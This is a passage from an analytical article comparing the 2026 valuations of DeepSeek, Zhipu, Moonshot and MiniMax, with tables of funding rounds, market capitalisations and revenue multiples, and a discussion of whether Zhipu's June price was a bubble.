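| DeepSeek | $52 billion (closed) | $52 billion (closed) | $52 billion (closed), $74 billion (talks) | $90 billion (closed) |
| Zhipu | $83 billion (market) | $138 billion (market) | $66–89 billion (market) | $22 billion (market) |
| Moonshot | $20 billion (closed), $30 billion (talks) | $20 billion (closed), $30 billion (talks) | $35 billion (closed), $50 billion (talks) | $50 billion (closed) |
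| MiniMax | $17 billion (market) | $25 billion (market) | $12 billion (market) | $7 billion (market) |

Some figures don't exactly match the dates given for them. The market values for 16 June are from the previous day, and MiniMax's September value uses the price of its July share placement. Moonshot's $20 billion round closed sometime before 30 June. Only unnamed sources have said that its $50 billion round closed.

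The December values of the two listed companies are strikingly low. Late on 27 November, Zhipu's shares traded at HK$350.40, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股国产大模型双雄联袂走强 智谱、MINIMAX-W盘中均大涨超18%* (2026). That is well under half the HK$892.50 conversion price of Zhipu's bonds. With the 488 million shares it had in November, the company was worth:

HK$350.40 × 488 million shares = HK$171 billion, or about $22 billion.

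Its gains of 3% and 2% on 3 and 4 December hardly change this. *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%* (伊, 2026) gave MiniMax's share price on 7 December as HK$175.20, up just over 12% that day, and its market capitalisation as HK$61.8 billion. The shares had therefore closed at about HK$156 on 4 December, valuing MiniMax at about HK$55 billion ($7 billion). StepFun, at an estimated $8.5 billion after its May round, would rank above it.

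The next table ranks the four companies by valuation, first using only completed deals and then using the figure under discussion for any company that was in talks.

| Date | Completed prices only | Using prices from talks |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June | Zhipu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | the same |
| 22 June | Zhipu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot | Zhipu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax |
| Early September | Zhipu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax (with Zhipu at $66 billion) |
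| Early December | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax | the same |

Zhipu ranks above DeepSeek whichever day in June is used for the comparison. On 9 June, during a steep fall, Zhipu was worth HK$506.5 billion ($65 billion), according to 鞭牛士's *智谱和MiniMax大跌超8%* (2026). At its low point three days later it was worth $63 billion, still a fifth more than DeepSeek.

DeepSeek overtook Zhipu before DeepSeek's second round closed, because Zhipu's shares fell. By early October they had dropped to HK$626.50, according to 国际投行研究报告's *智谱万亿过山车* (2026), a self-published article. At that price Zhipu was worth $37 billion to $39 billion, depending on how many new shares it had issued by then, well below the $52 billion at which investors had valued DeepSeek in June. DeepSeek's second round then widened the gap.

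Moonshot passed Zhipu at almost the same time. In the first days of October it was just behind Zhipu, based on its July valuation of $35 billion, and it moved ahead on 6 October with the news of its $50 billion round.

### Which DeepSeek price to use in September

Stockopedia reported that Zhipu had lost nearly half its value by the end of August. That would leave it worth $72 billion or $89 billion, depending on which June peak Stockopedia meant, or about $66 billion if the fall is measured from the widely quoted milestone of HK$1 trillion.

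The lowest figure seems the most plausible. Zhipu was also worth $66 billion on 17 July, when its shares closed at HK$1,107 (孙, 2026, *智谱股价大跌28.49%，市值蒸发1775亿*). By early October, the shares were trading at little more than half that price.

At $66 billion, Zhipu's valuation was $14 billion above DeepSeek's in its last completed round and $8 billion below the 500 billion yuan ($74 billion) pre-money valuation that DeepSeek was seeking. Adding the planned 50 billion yuan of new money would have brought DeepSeek's valuation to about $81 billion, higher than all but the highest estimate for Zhipu.

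The completed price was the better one to use at the time, because the talks had already stopped once in July and could have stopped again. Investors did eventually buy at 500 billion yuan, so the asking price turned out to be a good guide. It had been a very poor guide in April, when the asking price was $10 billion, a fifth of the valuation at which investors bought two months later.

Comparing one company's asking price with another's last completed round is worse than using either measure for both. Moonshot's $50 billion asking price was a pre-money figure, so raising a little over $2 billion would have put it above the valuation from DeepSeek's completed round in June. Anyone who compared the two figures could have concluded that Moonshot was about to become China's most valuable unlisted AI developer.

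### Revenue multiples

Zhipu's multiple at its June peak depends enormously on which revenue figure one uses. At the close on 22 June its market capitalisation in yuan was:

HK$1,075 billion ÷ 7.8 × 6.75 = 930 billion yuan.

Its revenue in 2025 was 724 million yuan, and its cloud business had annualised revenue of about 1.7 billion yuan in March 2026. The two multiples are:

930 billion ÷ 724 million = about 1,280

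930 billion ÷ 1.7 billion = about 550

Press reports from the same week used both methods. Beijing Daily's *智谱市值冲破万亿港元 国产大模型站上价值重估起点* (2026) put Zhipu's market capitalisation at more than 1,000 times its sales, while 虎嗅 gave a multiple of about 500 because it used annualised revenue and rounded the market capitalisation to HK$1 trillion. 虎嗅 also gave multiples of 34 for OpenAI and 22 for Anthropic, both based on annualised revenue, so the comparable figure for Zhipu is 550.

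By July, several Chinese media outlets were putting Zhipu's annualised revenue at $1 billion, according to 孙. Dividing the June peak by that figure gives a multiple of only 138.

The annualised $1 billion, about 560 million yuan a month, is hard to reconcile with Zhipu's half-year accounts. The cloud business was selling about 142 million yuan a month in March, and its sales for the half-year totalled 825 million. If it sold at least as much in April and May as in March, it sold at most 400 million in June, even assuming no sales in January and February. Either sales jumped again in July, or the $1 billion includes something other than accounting revenue, such as subscriptions paid in advance.

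The table below uses annualised revenue for all six companies. The first three columns of figures cover funding rounds and market values from March to June, with Zhipu and MiniMax valued at their share prices on 22 June.

| Company | Valuation, March–June | Annualised revenue | Multiple | Valuation, latest | Annualised revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $52 billion | $400 million (July) | 130 | $90 billion | $1 billion (September) | 90 |
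| Zhipu | $138 billion | $250 million (March) | 550 | $22 billion | $1 billion (July) | 22 |
| Moonshot | $20 billion | $300 million (June) | 67 | $50 billion | $1 billion (August) | 50 |
| MiniMax | $25 billion | $150 million (February) | 165 | $7 billion | $234 million (first half, doubled) | 30 |
| OpenAI | $852 billion | $24 billion (March) | 36 | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion (November) | 25 |
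| Anthropic | $965 billion | $47 billion (May) | 21 | $2.2 trillion | $81 billion (October) | 27 |

In June, the listed Chinese companies had the highest multiples of value to sales, assuming DeepSeek's leaked annualised revenue was right. By December, the two unlisted Chinese companies had overtaken them. Zhipu's multiple fell by 96%, to slightly below those of OpenAI and Anthropic, because its value dropped to less than a sixth of its earlier level while its reported sales quadrupled.

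Several of these multiples could be substantially wrong. DeepSeek's June multiple is about 430 based on its actual sales from January to July. OpenAI's rises from 25 to 31 based on its actual third-quarter revenue, and Anthropic's falls from 27 to about 20 without the shares that staff may receive later. The revenue figures for Zhipu and MiniMax are the oldest, and both companies had been growing fast, so their true December multiples are probably lower.

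### Why multiples mislead for fast-growing companies

Suppose a company's sales double every quarter. In its first year it sells 1, 2, 4 and 8 million yuan of services, a total of 15 million. Its latest quarter's sales, annualised, are 32 million. If sales keep doubling, the next year's total will be 240 million. At a valuation of 2.4 billion yuan, the company is worth 160 times last year's revenue, 75 times its annualised revenue and 10 times next year's revenue. If its sales were flat, all three multiples would be the same.

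DeepSeek's June valuation was more than 7,000 times its 2025 revenue of about $7 million. The ratio is extreme mostly because DeepSeek barely tried to sell anything that year.

Annualised revenue reduces this problem, but a figure based on the month after a model release can overstate what customers spend over a year. Dolphin Research's *Zhipu Take* (2026) found that Zhipu's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, grew by about 40% a month on average between January and June, but by only about 8% a month after March. Usage usually surged for about a month after a release and then settled down.

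Revenue multiples also don't account for how much of its revenue a company keeps. DeepSeek's gross margin was 44.6% in its leaked accounts for January to July, and Zhipu's was 26% in the first half of the year. If those margins held, DeepSeek was worth about 200 times its annualised gross profit in December and Zhipu about 85 times. That made DeepSeek about 2.4 times as expensive as Zhipu, compared with about four times by revenue. MiniMax, with a gross margin of 18%, looks much more expensive by this measure, at roughly 165 times.

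### Whether private and market prices are comparable

One argument against comparing private valuations with public market values is that private prices rarely change. On 17 July, Zhipu's shares fell 28.5% and the company lost about HK$205 billion ($26 billion) in market value, half of DeepSeek's valuation. Fortune attributed Zhipu's two-day slide to Moonshot's Kimi K3, though 孙 noted that the main Hong Kong and mainland indices all reached new lows that day and that chip shares led the fall. DeepSeek faced the same new competitor and nervous investors, but nobody was trading its shares, so its last completed valuation stayed at $52 billion.

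The terms of a private round also affect the price. DeepSeek's lock-up and lack of voting rights would account for Zhipu's whole lead on 16 June only if they had reduced DeepSeek's price by 37%. That is a large discount, but a possible one for shares that nobody can sell until 2031.

Some private shares carry extra protection, such as the buy-back rights that came with MiniMax's preferred shares before its IPO. This protection makes them worth more than ordinary shares, so applying their price to every share overstates the company's value.

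Market prices can also be unreliable, because they may rest on very few traded shares. Zhipu's first large lock-up ended on 8 July, and the shares rose more than 13% that day, to a market value of HK$813.7 billion ($104 billion), according to 鲍, in *解禁日“不跌反涨”近13%后，智谱折价配售315亿港元*. Shortly before, investors holding nearly 70% of the newly tradable shares had said they would keep them. The price that day depended partly on those promises, and it gives little indication of what would have happened if those investors had tried to sell.

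However, investors actually paid both kinds of price, often after similar negotiations. It would be odd to accept DeepSeek's June round as a valuation but reject Zhipu's July placement, which raised almost as much from outside investors. The placement also shows that a negotiated price can be unsound, since its buyers paid HK$1,588 a share and had lost 78% by 27 November.

A private valuation may be out of date, but it is rarely independent of the stock market, because negotiators watch share prices. Zhipu's share price probably pushed up DeepSeek's asking price in the spring, and OpenAI lowered its asking price after AI shares fell in the autumn.

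Market prices had also become more reliable by December because far more shares could be traded. By November Zhipu had sold about 17% of its shares to the public and selected investors, compared with a free float of under 3% at its listing. 虎嗅 expected about 65% of MiniMax's shares to be tradable after its October lock-up ended. Other distortions remained, such as forced buying by index funds. MiniMax joined the Hang Seng China Enterprises Index on 7 December, 伊 reported, so funds tracking the index had to buy its shares regardless of price.

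The comparison is useful when the gap between two companies is larger than the likely errors. Zhipu led DeepSeek by 60% on 16 June and by 165% on 22 June, and terms alone are unlikely to explain the second gap. DeepSeek's lead in December was even larger, and Zhipu would have had to quadruple in value to catch up. In September the gap was so small that the order depended on which price was used.

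Applying the fall in Zhipu's share price to the unlisted companies in the December ranking gives a similar result. Zhipu's shares fell 44% between early October and 27 November. If DeepSeek and Moonshot had lost the same percentage since their last funding rounds, they would be worth about $50 billion and $28 billion, and the ranking would not change. But investors had first discussed the valuations for those rounds in the summer, when Zhipu was worth at least $66 billion, three times its value in late November. If DeepSeek and Moonshot had also lost two thirds of their value since then, DeepSeek would be worth $30 billion and still rank first, while Moonshot would be worth about $17 billion and rank below Zhipu.

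The harsher test is probably too pessimistic, because investors went ahead with both rounds in October, after Zhipu had already fallen a long way, and doubled the amount DeepSeek raised. Still, Moonshot's second place is much less certain than DeepSeek's first.

### Whether the prices were a bubble

In June the argument was mainly about Zhipu. Beijing Daily reported that the media had nicknamed Zhipu's price-to-sales ratio the "price-to-dream ratio" (市梦率). The paper pointed out that Zhipu had overtaken the long-established companies JD.com, NetEase, Xiaomi, Meituan and Baidu in market value, and doubted that its earnings could catch up with its valuation.

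Catching up would take four to five years of doubling revenue, slightly less than 虎嗅's estimate of five or six. If the market capitalisation stayed at HK$1 trillion, four doublings would reduce a revenue multiple of 500 to 31, lower than OpenAI's, and a fifth would reduce it to 16, lower than Anthropic's. Shareholders would gain nothing over that period.

Dolphin Research took a more favourable view of Zhipu but still found its valuation of about $150 billion hard to justify. It calculated that investors must have been assuming annualised revenue near $1 billion in June, four times the last official figure, and then growth of 30% a month for another six months, to about $5 billion. Anthropic had grown that fast when it was the same size.

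If anything, Dolphin's calculation favoured Zhipu. It used multiples of about 30 to 60 for Anthropic, but Anthropic's May funding round valued the company at about 21 times annualised revenue. At that multiple, Zhipu would have needed about $6.7 billion in annualised revenue to justify its closing value on 22 June.

Dolphin nevertheless thought Zhipu deserved a premium. GLM-5.2 had briefly ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index, and Dolphin saw Zhipu as the only Chinese developer comparable to OpenAI and Anthropic when governments might start treating the best models as strategic assets. The American cut-off of Claude Fable 5 had excited investors, but Dolphin did not expect it to bring Zhipu much revenue because the restrictions were reportedly already easing. Even in Dolphin's optimistic case, with annualised revenue of $1 billion by September and $1.73 billion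 by December, Zhipu would have ended the year valued at about 80 times revenue, nearly twice the multiple Dolphin used for Anthropic.

JPMorgan defended the price more firmly. In early July, it raised its target for Zhipu's shares from HK$1,800 to HK$2,000, 鲍 reported. It considered GLM-5.2 competitive worldwide and argued that investors had not fully priced in the potential growth from open weights. At HK$2,000 a share, Zhipu would have been worth about $114 billion. To match Anthropic's May revenue multiple at that valuation, Zhipu would have needed annualised revenue of about $5.6 billion, more than 20 times its March figure.

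Zhipu's shares fell 85% between their June peak and 27 November, although its business did fairly well. If the July reports were right, it reached $1 billion two months earlier than in Dolphin's optimistic case. In November, 证券时报 reported that more than 10 million developers had registered on its cloud platform. On Databricks, an American data platform, Zhipu's GLM models accounted for over 60% of the tokens customers used with open-weight models.

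That fall doesn't prove that the June price was irrational, because investors didn't yet know that Kimi K3 would come out in July, that AI shares would fall around the world, or how thin Zhipu's margins were. But the price was too high, as the critics had said, even though the optimists were largely right about demand. It required sales to grow by 30% a month, which left no room for a strong competitor, and Chinese developers had been overtaking one another every few months. Analysts' forecast of 5 billion yuan of revenue for 2026 implies an average annualised rate of about $1.2 billion in the second half of the year, far below the $5 billion that Dolphin had calculated.

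By December, the same question applied more to DeepSeek and Moonshot. The growth their valuations require depends on the return investors want and the multiple the companies eventually have. The table assumes that investors want 20% a year for five years, which means valuations must rise about 2.5-fold, and that the multiple settles at 10 as growth slows. It ignores any new shares the companies sell in the meantime, which would raise the required growth.

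| Company and price | Revenue multiple | Growth needed each year for five years |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, 22 June | 550 | 167% |
| DeepSeek, second round | 90 | 86% |
| Moonshot, October round | 50 | 66% |
| MiniMax, 4 December | 30 | 49% |
| Anthropic, 4 December | 27 | 46% |
| OpenAI, November | 25 | 44% |
| Zhipu, 27 November | 22 | 40% |

DeepSeek would need annualised revenue of about $22 billion by late 2031, slightly less than OpenAI had in March 2026. If its valuation settled at 20 times revenue instead of 10, growth of 62% a year would be enough. Few companies keep up such growth for five years, though it does not look extreme for a company whose revenue in seven months was ten times that of the previous year. DeepSeek would have to do it with scarce chips and low prices, and its founder has told investors that revenue is not his priority.

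Some of the investors competing for places in the second round preferred to judge DeepSeek by its chances of reaching AGI. Nobody can check that argument against a revenue forecast, and it could justify almost any price. It also applies to every laboratory with similar ambitions, including Zhipu, whose founder has said he is pursuing AGI. In December, Zhipu's shares were available at about a quarter of DeepSeek's price per dollar of sales.
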